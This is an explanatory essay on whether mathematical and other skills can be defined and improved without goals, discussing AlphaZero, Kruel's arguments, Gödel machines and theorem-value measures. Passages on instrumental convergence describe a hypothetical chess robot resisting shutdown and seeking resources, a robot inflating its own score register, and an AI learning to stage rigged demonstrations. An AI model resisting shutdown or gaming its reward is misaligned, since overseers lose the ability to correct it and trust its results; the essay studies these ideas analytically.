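# Whether skills such as mathematical ability can be defined and improved without first specifying goals

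## Chess, mathematics and the question of goals

Mathematical ability, like skill at chess or translation, comes in degrees, and people rank one another by it without asking what anyone hopes to achieve. Whether such a skill can be defined and improved without first specifying goals matters in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) because many researchers expect some AI systems to improve themselves. A system that alters itself needs a way to tell a better version from a worse one. On one view, that standard has to come from the system's ultimate goals, so a system with no clear goal could not get better at anything. On the opposing view, skills such as mathematics have their own standards, which serve almost any goal.

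Skill at chess seems easy to define because the rules specify the goal. *Article 1* of the laws of chess published by FIDE, the international chess federation, gives each player the objective of attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A player who achieves this wins, and if neither player can possibly achieve it, the game is a draw. Two strangers will agree on the result of any finished game, and a player's strength is defined by their results over many games.

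Mathematics has rules at least as exact, but they govern proofs. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise artificial language, where every statement either is an agreed starting point (an axiom or a definition) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Take a system that builds the whole numbers from 0 and a "successor" operation S, so that 1 means S(0) and 2 means S(S(0)). Give it two rules for addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then

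1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = S(S(0)) = 2,

and each equals sign rests on a definition or on one of the two rules. A proof checker is a program that goes through such a list and decides mechanically whether every step follows the rules. Lean, which many mathematicians use, is one.

The same checker would accept the theorems 17 + 0 = 17, 18 + 0 = 18, and so on without end. Unlike chess, which has checkmate, mathematics has no goal built into its rules. Nothing in those rules makes the next theorem in this series less valuable than a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

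Proving a single theorem is quite like playing a game, because once somebody has picked a statement to prove, success is as definite as it is in chess. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, where they trained a language model to write proofs for the proof assistant Lean. Formal mathematics, like a game, has an automatic check of success, but it has no opponent. A chess program that plays against itself faces an opponent that improves as it does, whereas a prover faces a set of statements, and if one of them is too hard, nothing in the set-up produces an easier one to start on.

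In *Designing Game of Theorems*, Nagashima (2019) looked for the missing win condition. In the simplest design, two provers attempt the same collection of known theorems, and whichever proves more wins. He thought this would probably not be enough. Suppose the collection holds a hundred known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture. Once a prover could prove the hundred but not Goldbach, improvement would stall, because no small change to the prover would raise its score. He proposed letting provers score one another on intermediate statements, weighted by how much each seems to help with a target conjecture, which the user still has to specify.

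### The basic terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. Someone who plays the piano for the love of it has playing as a final goal. If she takes extra shifts to pay for a better piano, earning the money is an instrumental goal. Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that "want" can be a metaphor when the agent is a machine, since the system only needs to act as if it had the goal.

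A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, a family might rate a week at the beach 10, a week in the mountains 7 and a week at home 2. Some sets of preferences can't be represented this way. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The number for Memphis would have to be larger than itself, and the traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel only to return to where he started.

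An evaluative standard is any rule that ranks performances, or versions of a system, as better or worse. It differs from a goal because it applies regardless of what anyone wants. The answer key to a spelling test ranks all the pupils, including those who don't care about spelling. A father who deliberately loses a chess game to his daughter achieves his goal even though he has lost under the rules of chess.

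Self-improvement is a process in which a system's own actions make later versions of it more capable. For example, a student who teaches herself to take better notes learns everything afterwards a little faster. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related ideas from more than two dozen publications. The early definitions tend not to give a standard for judging improvement. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of machines that could design "even better machines", and Omohundro in 2007 described a system that changes itself "in order to improve itself", but neither phrase specifies what the system gets better at. Several recent definitions name a job instead. The "superhuman coder" of Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in 2025, for example, can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply.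 A list of job tasks is also a standard for judging improvement, but it already reflects an employer's goals.

### How a reward turns a standard into a skill

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use an evaluative standard to train a system. The system acts, some procedure gives the result a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions leading to higher numbers become more likely. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare this with testing animals. Nobody can explain the task to an animal, so experimenters reward the right behaviour with food. Legg and Hutter warn that a poor score may therefore mean either that the animal failed at the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

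AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a good example of how little a standard needs to contain. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game, then had it play against itself, starting from random moves. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a set of probabilities p for the possible moves and a number v, its prediction of the final result. A search through possible continuations yields a second set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules fix the outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then changes the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

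l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term shrinks as the prediction approaches the actual result, and the second as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third, weighted by c, keeps the parameters small. The program generates everything in this formula except z, which comes from the rules of the game. This was enough for AlphaZero to overtake Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The finished version lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish.

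AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program that AlphaZero built on, tested improvement more explicitly. Each new version played the best previous one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept updating a single network. So a system can improve without a step that compares the new version with the old, provided that each game still ends in a score.

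The resulting skill is narrow. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but they trained a separate network for each game, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The training method carried over from one game to the next, but what counted as improvement had to come from each game's rules.

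This does not settle what AlphaZero wants, if it wants anything. The training algorithm used the outcome z as a standard for the network, which is different from z being a goal of the trained system. Omohundro shows how a score and a goal can diverge with an imaginary chess robot that records its wins in an internal register. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing chess, but doing so gains it nothing if its utility function depends on games actually won.

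### Two theses about goals and ability

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating decimals of pi forever. Bostrom allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a powerful system a goal of their choosing. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and other philosophers object to the thesis in any form.

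Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued for it in terms of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is again a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It cannot win if it is switched off, so it has reason to resist being switched off. It also has reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would help it win, and to improve itself, since learning faster would make it play better in future games. He said in his talk that he did not care what the goal was; the same pressures would apply.

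Bostrom makes a more guarded claim, that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses both assume that ability can be described apart from final goals. To say that a system whose goal is to count sand is as intelligent as one whose goal is to calculate pi, one needs a description of intelligence that fits both. If "intelligent" meant "good at counting sand" for one and "good at calculating pi" for the other, their levels of intelligence could not be compared, and the claim that any level can go with any goal would have no clear meaning. Bostrom describes intelligence as general skill at prediction,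 planning and means-ends reasoning. The convergence thesis needs a similarly general description of cognitive enhancement, which Bostrom lists among the things that nearly every agent has reason to seek. If enhancement meant something different for each goal, these agents would not be seeking the same thing.

Even Salib, a dissenter, relies on the assumption. He accepts both theses but argues that an AI able to improve itself would often choose not to, because the improved system might turn on the original. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. His argument makes sense only if the new system can be more capable than the old one, measured on the same scale, while pursuing a different goal.

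Means-ends reasoning needs an end, though it does not matter which. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that was not limited to any particular senses, environments or goals, and they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition still assumes that the agent has some goal. According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. Under this definition, then, intelligence is independent of any particular goal but not of goals altogether. That limited independence seems to be all the two theses require.

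Mathematical ability is also more specific than intelligence. Bostrom concedes that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on an agent's final goals and situation. An agent with reliable experts to consult may have little use for its own knowledge, and if knowledge takes resources to acquire or maintain, the agent may prefer to have less. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Even if nearly every agent gains from better reasoning in general, the same may well not be true of better mathematics.

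### Three separate questions

Skill at chess can be defined mostly from the rules of the game, which define winning. A definition of mathematical skill would have to specify which theorems count and how much, and it is not obvious that anyone could do this without relying on somebody's goals.

A good definition of mathematical ability would not guarantee that a system could improve at it, since the definition might refer to something nobody can compute and so be useless for training. A system can improve without first having a goal if people outside it supply the standard, as Silver and colleagues did for AlphaZero. The harder case is a system that has to judge its own changes, which Alexander Kruel, a critic of forecasts about self-improving AI, thought impossible without a coherent and specific goal.

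An agent with a vague goal, such as "have a good life", may find it hard to decide what to work on. A goal is vague if it doesn't rank some outcomes, or if the agent doesn't know the ranking or can't yet compute it. A chess program doesn't face this difficulty because someone has already chosen the game, but a mathematician has to choose problems, and so does a program that invents its own. The agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) trained only on problems it had set itself, and it also got steadily better at proving theorems written by people, including 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene. However, the part of such a system that invents theorems tends to produce artificially complex ones of no fundamental importance. Others had met this problem in practice, and Chen and Li (2026) start from it in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving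 Algorithms*.

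## The argument that self-improvement needs a standard of success

Alexander Kruel explained his doubts about self-improving AI in 2011 and 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Many members expected that an AI able to rewrite its own program would keep making itself more intelligent until it far surpassed people. Kruel replied that such a system would have to judge whether each rewrite had succeeded. He doubted that it would work at all if its goal was incoherent or too vague for it to tell success from failure.

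He never laid the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. To improve is to move from a lower-ranked state to a higher-ranked one.
2. A ranking needs an evaluative standard.
3. An agent's standard comes from its own goals.
4. A vague or incoherent goal supplies no standard.

It follows that an agent whose goals are all vague or incoherent cannot improve itself.

Kruel wrote in 2013 that evolution produced cats without intending to. Suppose somebody wants a machine that outdoes evolution by planning ahead, and wants it to produce "qucks" instead of cats. Nobody knows what a quck is, so the machine can't look for one, however well it plans. The hard part of the job is defining what to look for. Kruel also imagined asking a self-driving car for the shortest route from Gotham City to Atlantis. Both places are fictional, so no route is shorter than any other. No route-finding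 program is therefore better than any other at this task, and a program that improves route-finders would have no way to make them better at it.

Kruel's example from 2011 is a generally intelligent agent that can rewrite itself and is designed to maximize expected utility (the average utility of possible outcomes, weighted by probability), but whose utility function is empty. Kruel thought it would do nothing, because nobody had filled in the utilities. Even if its makers then gave it the goal of calculating pi, he saw no reason for it to examine or protect that goal unless they had built in an incentive to do so.

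One of Kruel's main examples was mathematics, which has no equivalent of checkmate. He thought that an instruction to improve oneself was about as vague as an instruction to be better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the leading living mathematicians. In the 2013 comment, he wrote that a chess AI is considerably harder to design than an AI that discovers interesting and useful mathematics. He almost certainly meant the reverse, because he went on to explain the difficulty by saying that chess is much easier to formalize.

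In 2011 he had also asked why no learning algorithm had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero did so six years later. This removed one of his reasons for doubting that AI would advance quickly, but it fits the argument about standards quite well, because the rules of chess already determine who has won.

### Evolution and the missing designer

A blog post, *The AI Singularity* (2023), makes a similar argument. In its story, people believe a rigged demonstration of an improved AI because they have no criteria for "better". The post then considers the objection that natural selection has no aim, yet it turned simple organisms into ones that see and fly. It replies that evolution would produce an endless family tree of AIs, none of them necessarily better than the others.

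This is partly right. Selection ranks organisms only by how well they reproduce in a particular place. White fur hides a hare in snow and exposes it on bare ground, so there is no overall ranking of hares by colour. But within a single snowy valley, white hares survive more often than brown ones, and over the generations the hares there become harder for a fox to see. Selection therefore acts as a standard. Evolution is consistent with the claim that improvement needs a standard, but it shows that nobody has to write the standard down and that the things being ranked don't have to know about it.

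Human abilities, for example, were shaped by a standard, genetic fitness, that is not one of the goals most humans have. *Thou Art Godshatter* discusses why animals are not born with a concept of genetic fitness. An animal that knew fatty food usually led to more descendants could stop eating it once that was no longer true. Evolution instead gave animals separate drives, such as a taste for fat, and people later invented cookies and condoms, which satisfy those drives without helping anyone reproduce.

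It may be impossible to state that standard exactly. According to *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, there is no answer to whether evolution "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genome, because evolution can't want anything. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, since a hare that escapes the fox does better by either measure.

Kruel had already allowed for some of this. He used the quck to argue that evolution has no particular target, whereas an AI that redesigns itself is supposed to have one. Evolution shows that a standard can exist without a goal, but hares don't choose their own changes, and an agent that does still needs some way to apply a standard.

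### Whether every capable system has a goal

Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, answered Kruel in 2013 by rejecting the idea of a vague goal. He took goals to be the outcomes that a system tends to produce. He argued that an outcome can be complicated but can't be logically incoherent, so a goal can't be incoherent either. Kruel had asked how a computer could win at chess without having checkmate as a final goal. Bensinger pointed out that people win at chess although evolution did not design them for it. Kruel replied that culture, education and challenges from others had taught people to play and to care about winning.

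Another member of the forum tried to construct an incoherent goal, arguing that painting everything red and painting everything blue are each clear goals, but a system that aims to do both seems to have an incoherent one. Bensinger replied that this wasn't a goal, since nothing could bring it about. The other member objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals too, because they also tend to produce certain outcomes. Bensinger agreed that one could talk about them this way but saw little use in it. He thought it helps to speak of goals when a system is too complicated for anyone to follow its workings but its results are predictable.

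The same member then described two robots that paint things blue. Someone installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One robot presses the button and stops painting, because its work is done. The other ignores the button and keeps painting. Both produced the same outcome before the button was installed, but the first adjusts its actions to whatever makes things look blue to people, while the second may just be a machine that paints.

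The difference matters for self-improvement. Suppose each robot can install new software that would make it paint twice as fast but in green. The robot that pressed the button could reject the software, because it has some internal way of telling that green paint leads to fewer blue-looking things. The other robot may have no such way of telling. An observer can describe what it tends to produce and call that its goal, but the robot can't use that description to decide what to install. Bensinger's definition makes every goal definite by describing it from the outside, whereas Kruel was asking what the system itself could use to judge a change.

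A 2011 discussion had raised a closely related question, whether "competence" means anything other than achieving goals. It began with Omohundro's claim that self-modifying systems will be motivated to make their objectives explicit, because later modifications are unlikely to preserve objectives that are only implicit in a complex program. The member who opened the discussion didn't see why this should apply to a program built from "shallow insights" that happens to make intelligent decisions although nobody gave it an explicit goal.

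One commenter replied that a system competent in arbitrary domains must have goals, because competence is the successful attainment of something. Another asked about a person who saves people on Mondays and kills people on Tuesdays, and is very competent at both. This commenter granted that the word "goal" could be stretched to cover such a person, but found it easier to describe competence without referring to goals. The first commenter accepted the broader use of "goal", replying that the person could be maximizing the number saved on Mondays plus the number killed on Tuesdays, and might, for example, put in less effort on Monday to be fresh for Tuesday.

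A critic objected that this much freedom would let one say a leaf in the wind is optimizing its obedience to the laws of physics, and that a theory that fits every possible behaviour predicts nothing. Bees were a useful example in the same discussion. They store honey that gets them through the winter without knowing that it will, so they achieve something without representing it as a goal.

Both sides seem to be partly right about the Monday rescuer. Calling someone competent at rescue requires a standard, such as how many people survive, and calling the same person a competent killer requires another, but neither requires a single goal that combines the two. Faster reflexes would be an improvement by both standards. An overall goal becomes necessary only when a change helps on one day and hurts on the other, because judging that change requires deciding how many Monday rescues are worth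 one Tuesday killing. Two of the participants later agreed that a self-improving AI built from shallow insights wouldn't necessarily settle on fixed values, and that it could be just as dangerous without them.

### How a goal can use a standard it did not supply

In 2013 another commenter gave Kruel a simpler answer, which was that an AI that makes paper clips does not have to aim at intelligence. It learns that it models the world better after certain actions, and that better models lead to more paper clips, so it takes those actions more often.

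The goal of making paper clips explains why this AI bothers to improve its models. To find out whether a model has improved, though, the AI can compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose the temperature on three days turns out to be 15, 17 and 19 degrees. One weather model had predicted 14, 17 and 20, and another had predicted 12, 17 and 23. A common way to score them is to square each error and add up the squares, which gives

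1² + 0² + 1² = 2 for the first model, and 3² + 0² + 4² = 25 for the second.

The first model did better when tested against the temperatures. A farmer and an ice-cream seller can agree on this even though their goals give them different reasons to care about the forecast's accuracy.

Kruel compared a vague goal to a hypothesis that makes no predictions, which even a perfect scientist could do nothing with. The comparison is good, but it also weakens his argument, because a scientist can test a hypothesis that does make predictions without knowing what anyone will use the result for.

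Bensinger relied on this kind of test in the essay that started the 2013 discussion. He thought it was easy to put a reasoning machine into a feedback loop with reality that rewards it for being smarter, but hard to build one that rewards it for better answers to ethical dilemmas. If a machine wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold, the collapse reveals the error, but no similar event follows a wrong moral judgement.

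An engineer can test a navigation program on the drives from Paris to Lyon and from London to Leeds, and improve it until it finds short routes quickly on any accurate map. She doesn't need to know where the car's owner will want to go. Kruel's example of a route from Gotham City to Atlantis seems to rule out progress because it allows only one trip, between two places that aren't on any map.

However, no system can predict everything, so it has to decide which predictions are worth improving. The farmer may care mostly about frost and the ice-cream seller about hot afternoons, and a model that is excellent at predicting one may be poor at predicting the other. Goals therefore affect the standard by determining how much each kind of error matters. Kruel also suspected that drives such as "improve yourself" would not emerge on their own in an intelligent system, and that programmers would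 have to define them, much as they would have to define success in mathematics. The paper clip example answers this only for a system that can already work out how a better model would lead to more paper clips.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler describes AI development without any such agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He notes that people develop AI by dividing the work into tasks such as collecting data, designing neural networks and testing the results. AI systems can take over more and more of these tasks as separate services, each with its own limited objective. A service that designs networks, for instance, might get a score for how accurate and fast its designs are. If the next generation of services uses those designs, AI is speeding up the improvement of AI, and no part of the system needs a final goal of becoming more intelligent.

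Drexler's picture is a strong objection to the premise that a system's standard must come from its own goals, because the collection of services improves even though it may have no goal as a whole. But people still choose the tasks and supply the standards. A translation service counts as better when it translates more accurately because its customers want accurate translations. Kruel could also reply that he was discussing a single AI that has to judge its own rewrites, with nobody to score it on each task.

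### What a vague goal can still decide

An AI with a vague goal may be better off than Kruel thought, because even a vague goal is usually enough to rank some options. For example, a town council that wants to make the town a nicer place to live might be unable to decide whether to replace a derelict car park with a playground or a swimming pool, and there may be no fact about which would be nicer. It can still tell that either would be better than the car park. Before it chooses between them, it can also tell that a builder who would do either job as well as other builders for half the price is a better choice.

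The same is true of an agent's choices about itself. If an agent can't decide between two aims, a change that helps with both is an improvement, and the agent can make it before deciding. The vagueness matters when a change helps with one aim at the expense of the other.

Kruel's pi example is a more awkward case. The instruction to compute as many digits of pi as possible doesn't specify how fast to work or how much energy and material to use. Kruel thought it far-fetched that a system with this instruction would race to take over the universe, and expected most systems with simple goals to do the minimum required. If the instruction really doesn't favor fast work over slow work, the system has no reason to become faster, but it still has a reason to fix a bug that produces wrong digits. A vague goal can therefore give a system reason to improve itself in some ways but not others.

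Kruel was right, however, about the empty utility function. If every outcome has the same value, no version of the agent leads to better outcomes than any other. The same is true of the goal of painting everything both red and blue if only complete success counts, because no possible outcome achieves it and they all score zero. If partial success counts, some outcomes can score higher than others. For example, a robot could get one point for each red object and one for each blue object.

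Circular preferences cause another problem. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, can rank any two of them. If an agent had such preferences among three versions of its own software, it could install each in turn, count every change as an improvement, and end up where it started. So an incoherent goal can settle many comparisons and still be useless as a guide to self-improvement, while a vague goal that leaves many comparisons open can be useful for those it does settle.

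### A machine that proves its own improvements

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that fully meets Kruel's demand. His Gödel machine, which he described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

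The machine receives a reward r at each step of its life, and its utility is the total reward it can expect from the present step t until the end of its life at T:

u = E[r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + … + r(T)].

The E stands for expected value, since the environment's behavior is uncertain. The programmers give the machine an ordinary initial program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. They also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, whatever they know about the environment, and the definition of u.

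The search program produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove a particular statement about them:

u(install this rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

The machine carries on as before until it finds a proof, then installs the rewrite, which may also replace the search program. The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the machine could gain by waiting, such as a better rewrite it might discover later. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite the machine accepts is optimal in the sense that it could not expect to do better by rejecting the rewrite and searching for another. This holds if the axioms are consistent and correctly describe the machine and its world.

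For example, suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward per step. A rewrite would take 10 steps to install, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then raise its reward to 1.5 units per step. Assume for simplicity that no other rewrite will become available. With 80 steps left, installing the rewrite would yield 70 × 1.5 = 105 units, compared with 80 for carrying on, so the machine should install it. With 25 steps left, installing it would yield 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 units, compared with 25, so the machine should not. Kruel had made the same point informally in 2011, when he suggested that a perfectly rational agent might do better to use the intelligence it already has than to try to gain more.

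The Gödel machine also makes his example of the empty utility function precise. If u has the same value whatever happens, the two sides of the inequality are always equal. A machine with correct and consistent axioms can never prove that one is greater, so it never replaces its original program.

Requiring proof makes the design very cautious. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Schmidhuber accepted that his machine must ignore some rewrites that would help it. In practice, it is extremely hard to prove that a change to a complicated program will help in a complicated world. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, replaces the proof with a test. Its coding system edits its own code, tries out the new versions on programming problems, and keeps a collection of working versions from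 which to develop others. The system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers chose the tests, and the system did not need a formal utility function to improve.

### Improvement from feedback in a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers an agent in a closed system, one that receives no new information from outside. An outside observer measures the agent's performance but doesn't interfere. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired capability if its feedback is sufficiently informative and aligned, its experience is broad enough, and it has sufficient capacity and resources, a condition he calls scale.

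A student working alone with a book of exercises and an answer key is in a similar position. The key gives her informative feedback if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If it marked every answer correct, she would learn nothing from it, just as the machine with a constant utility function learns nothing about which rewrite to choose. The feedback is aligned if it agrees with the standard of the examiner who will test her. A key full of misprints still distinguishes between answers, but she would learn the wrong ones. Coverage fails if all the exercises are about fractions and the examination includes geometry. Scale fails if she has only an afternoon to study, or can't remember what she has read.

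Schaul's position paper argues for these conditions but does not prove them. They describe what would be enough for improvement, and the paper doesn't show that an agent must satisfy them completely to improve at all. A student can learn something from an answer key with a few misprints. Schaul sets scale aside to ask what limits a closed system when computing power is plentiful. Feedback is the greatest difficulty, because its source must be inside the system and stay aligned with the observer's standard without further correction. If the source starts out slightly misaligned, the agent may get steadily better at the wrong thing.

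Kruel's argument doesn't cover this danger because it concerns agents that can't tell success from failure. The people who believe the rigged demonstration in *The AI Singularity* do give clear feedback, but an AI that learned from their applause would get better at staging demonstrations.

Kruel's argument wrongly assumes that an agent's standard must come from its own goals. In Schaul's setting, performance is whatever the outside observer measures, and the agent improves because its feedback agrees with that measure. Similarly, even if the student hates mathematics and works through the exercises out of boredom, the answer key will still improve her arithmetic, although it does not come from any goal of hers. Kruel's premise that vague goals supply no standard is also too strong, though it is true of a goal that values every outcome equally.

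Kruel was right that improvement needs a standard, and that something has to apply that standard to proposed changes. An agent without outside feedback, which has to decide for itself what counts as success, must fall back on its goals, however vague they are. A proof checker can provide feedback on whether a proof is correct, but "discover interesting mathematics" remains rather like "build a quck" until somebody can describe what makes one theorem more valuable than another.

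## What counts as being good at mathematics

Paul Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, must contain evenly spaced runs of every length. The numbers 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, for example, are a run of length five. Endre Szemerédi proved the conjecture. In doing so, he found that a simple model can approximate any very large network, and others later used this idea in problems unrelated to evenly spaced numbers. His proof was hard to follow. Hillel Furstenberg later gave a completely different one, based on an analogy with systems that change over time, and wrote a book on the theory behind it.

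Tao tells this story in *What is good mathematics?* (2007) to show how many different things mathematicians can do well. The story involves at least four skills: posing a problem, proving a given statement, forming a concept, and explaining mathematics to other people. Each could be judged by a standard, but some of these standards are much easier than others to state without mentioning a further goal.

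### Four skills and their standards

Proving has the clearest standard, because whether a proof passes a checker doesn't depend on why anyone wanted it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on unsolved problems with a checker designed to withstand cheating. A submission is accepted only if it proves the exact statement given, uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and passes a fresh check of every step. A system that made the statement trivially true by redefining a word in it would fail.

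Even here, the standard leaves out a kind of result that mathematicians value. The 3x + 1 problem, a famous open question, asks whether you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. If somebody showed that another conjecture implied the answer, mathematicians would often regard that as all that can be said about the other conjecture for now. Adamczewski and Bloom give no credit for such a result, because it neither proves nor disproves the statement they set.

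A checker is less help with posing problems, because it can confirm that a question is well formed but not that it is worth asking. *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021) quotes the mathematician David Hilbert, who said in 1900 that the value of a problem is often impossible to judge in advance because it depends on what science gains from it. Hilbert still thought there were general signs of a good problem, such as being clear and easy to state. The 3x + 1 problem is clear and easy to state, but so is the question of whether the trillionth prime number ends in 7, so these signs are not enough to show that a problem is good.

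Concepts are harder still to judge, because a definition can't be false. Suppose we call a number "glad" if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17 and has a 4 among its digits. This definition is as precise as that of a prime number, and a checker would accept both. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), gives an example of a more useful concept, "manifold", which replaced a long passage about coordinates and determinants that writers would otherwise have had to repeat. This suggests judging a concept by how much work it saves. "Glad" saves none, but judging that already requires some idea of which proofs people want.

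One way to assess mathematical ability is to fix a target and see whether a system can reach it without the concepts that people used. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test of this kind proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. A system would have to prove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. The known proof depends on a large body of modern geometry, so a successful system would probably have to invent much of that geometry or find a substitute. A checker could then verify the proof. The new concepts would count as useful because they made the proof possible, although someone would still have to choose the target.

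Early in 2026, it was unclear whether AI systems could do this kind of work. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), the reporter Joseph Howlett explains that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid had compared their proofs to nineteenth-century mathematics because they tended to combine existing tools in new ways. A mathematician would often invent a concept that made the problem easier. Howlett also mentions an exception, a proof that several mathematicians found beautiful and said they would never have thought of.

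The standard for a good explanation depends on the audience. Thurston found that he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. Depending on an audience isn't quite the same as depending on a goal, because a teacher can test whether a class has understood a proof without knowing what the pupils will do with it.

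A proof can also be correct but poorly explained. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. The best system answered nine correctly, but a third of its responses got negative average scores for exposition. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, thinks a proof can also be too smoothly written. An author who has struggled with a step usually leaves some trace of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use this to see where to slow down. If an AI removes these traces, the proof becomes harder to learn from, even though it is easier to read.

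### Counting true theorems

Although proving has a clear standard, the number of theorems proved is a poor measure of mathematical ability, because trivial sums such as 17 + 0 = 17 would count too. A simple program doing a million sums a second would prove 86.4 billion theorems a day, far more than any mathematician in history has proved. The writer Gwern makes the same point in *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* about automated provers, which can generate worthless theorems endlessly.

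Counting only unsolved problems doesn't help. Nobody has ever added most pairs of fifty-digit numbers, so each of those sums is, strictly speaking, an unsolved problem.

Thurston describes people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that they really wanted to understand something about primes rather than have the printout. A count of theorems therefore needs to give trivial ones less weight, and there are several obvious ways to do this.

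The first is proof length, since small sums have short proofs. But the program can move on to bigger numbers. By the two rules for addition given earlier, adding a million to a number takes about a million steps, and adding a billion takes a thousand times as many. One could count only the shortest proof of each theorem, but its length depends on what the prover may assume. In 2026, an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof took 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. The Lean version was so long mainly because the proof used a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. People decide what goes into such a library, presumably adding what they expect to need, so a measure of proof length already reflects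 their interests.

Difficulty looks more promising, though the evidence for it is limited. In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), a small AI prover made 32 attempts at each of about 8,500 theorems. It proved 8.2% of the theorems labelled as interesting, 17.5% of unlabelled theorems matched to them by area and statement size, and 38.1% of theorems chosen at random. Interesting theorems therefore seem to be harder, but the prover also failed on more than four-fifths of the matched theorems, and its failures added little information beyond proof size.

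It is also easy to produce hard theorems on demand. Someone could multiply two secret 300-digit primes, publish the product, and ask whether the smaller prime ends in 7. As far as anyone knows, nobody without the secret could answer this in a reasonable time, yet the answer would have no mathematical interest. Difficulty also depends on the prover. A better prover would make every theorem it can prove easier, but not all of them would become less interesting.

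Gwern prefers to judge a theorem by its later uses, which doesn't require anyone's opinion of it. He compares mathematics to a library of computer code, where a function is worth having if it shortens many other programs. By this measure, Szemerédi's idea about networks was a great success, while the sum of two random large numbers is worth nothing because nobody will need it again.

But trivial theorems can use each other. A program could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, use this to prove that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, use that for the next sum, and continue until the first theorem supports a million others. To exclude this, one has to count only uses in theorems that matter, which requires a standard for what matters. If that standard is also later use, the same question arises again, until one gets to a result that somebody wants for its own sake or for a purpose outside mathematics. Counting uses also tends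 to undervalue main results. *What makes a theorem interesting?* notes that these tend to come at the end of a file of formal mathematics, where nothing else in the file can use them.

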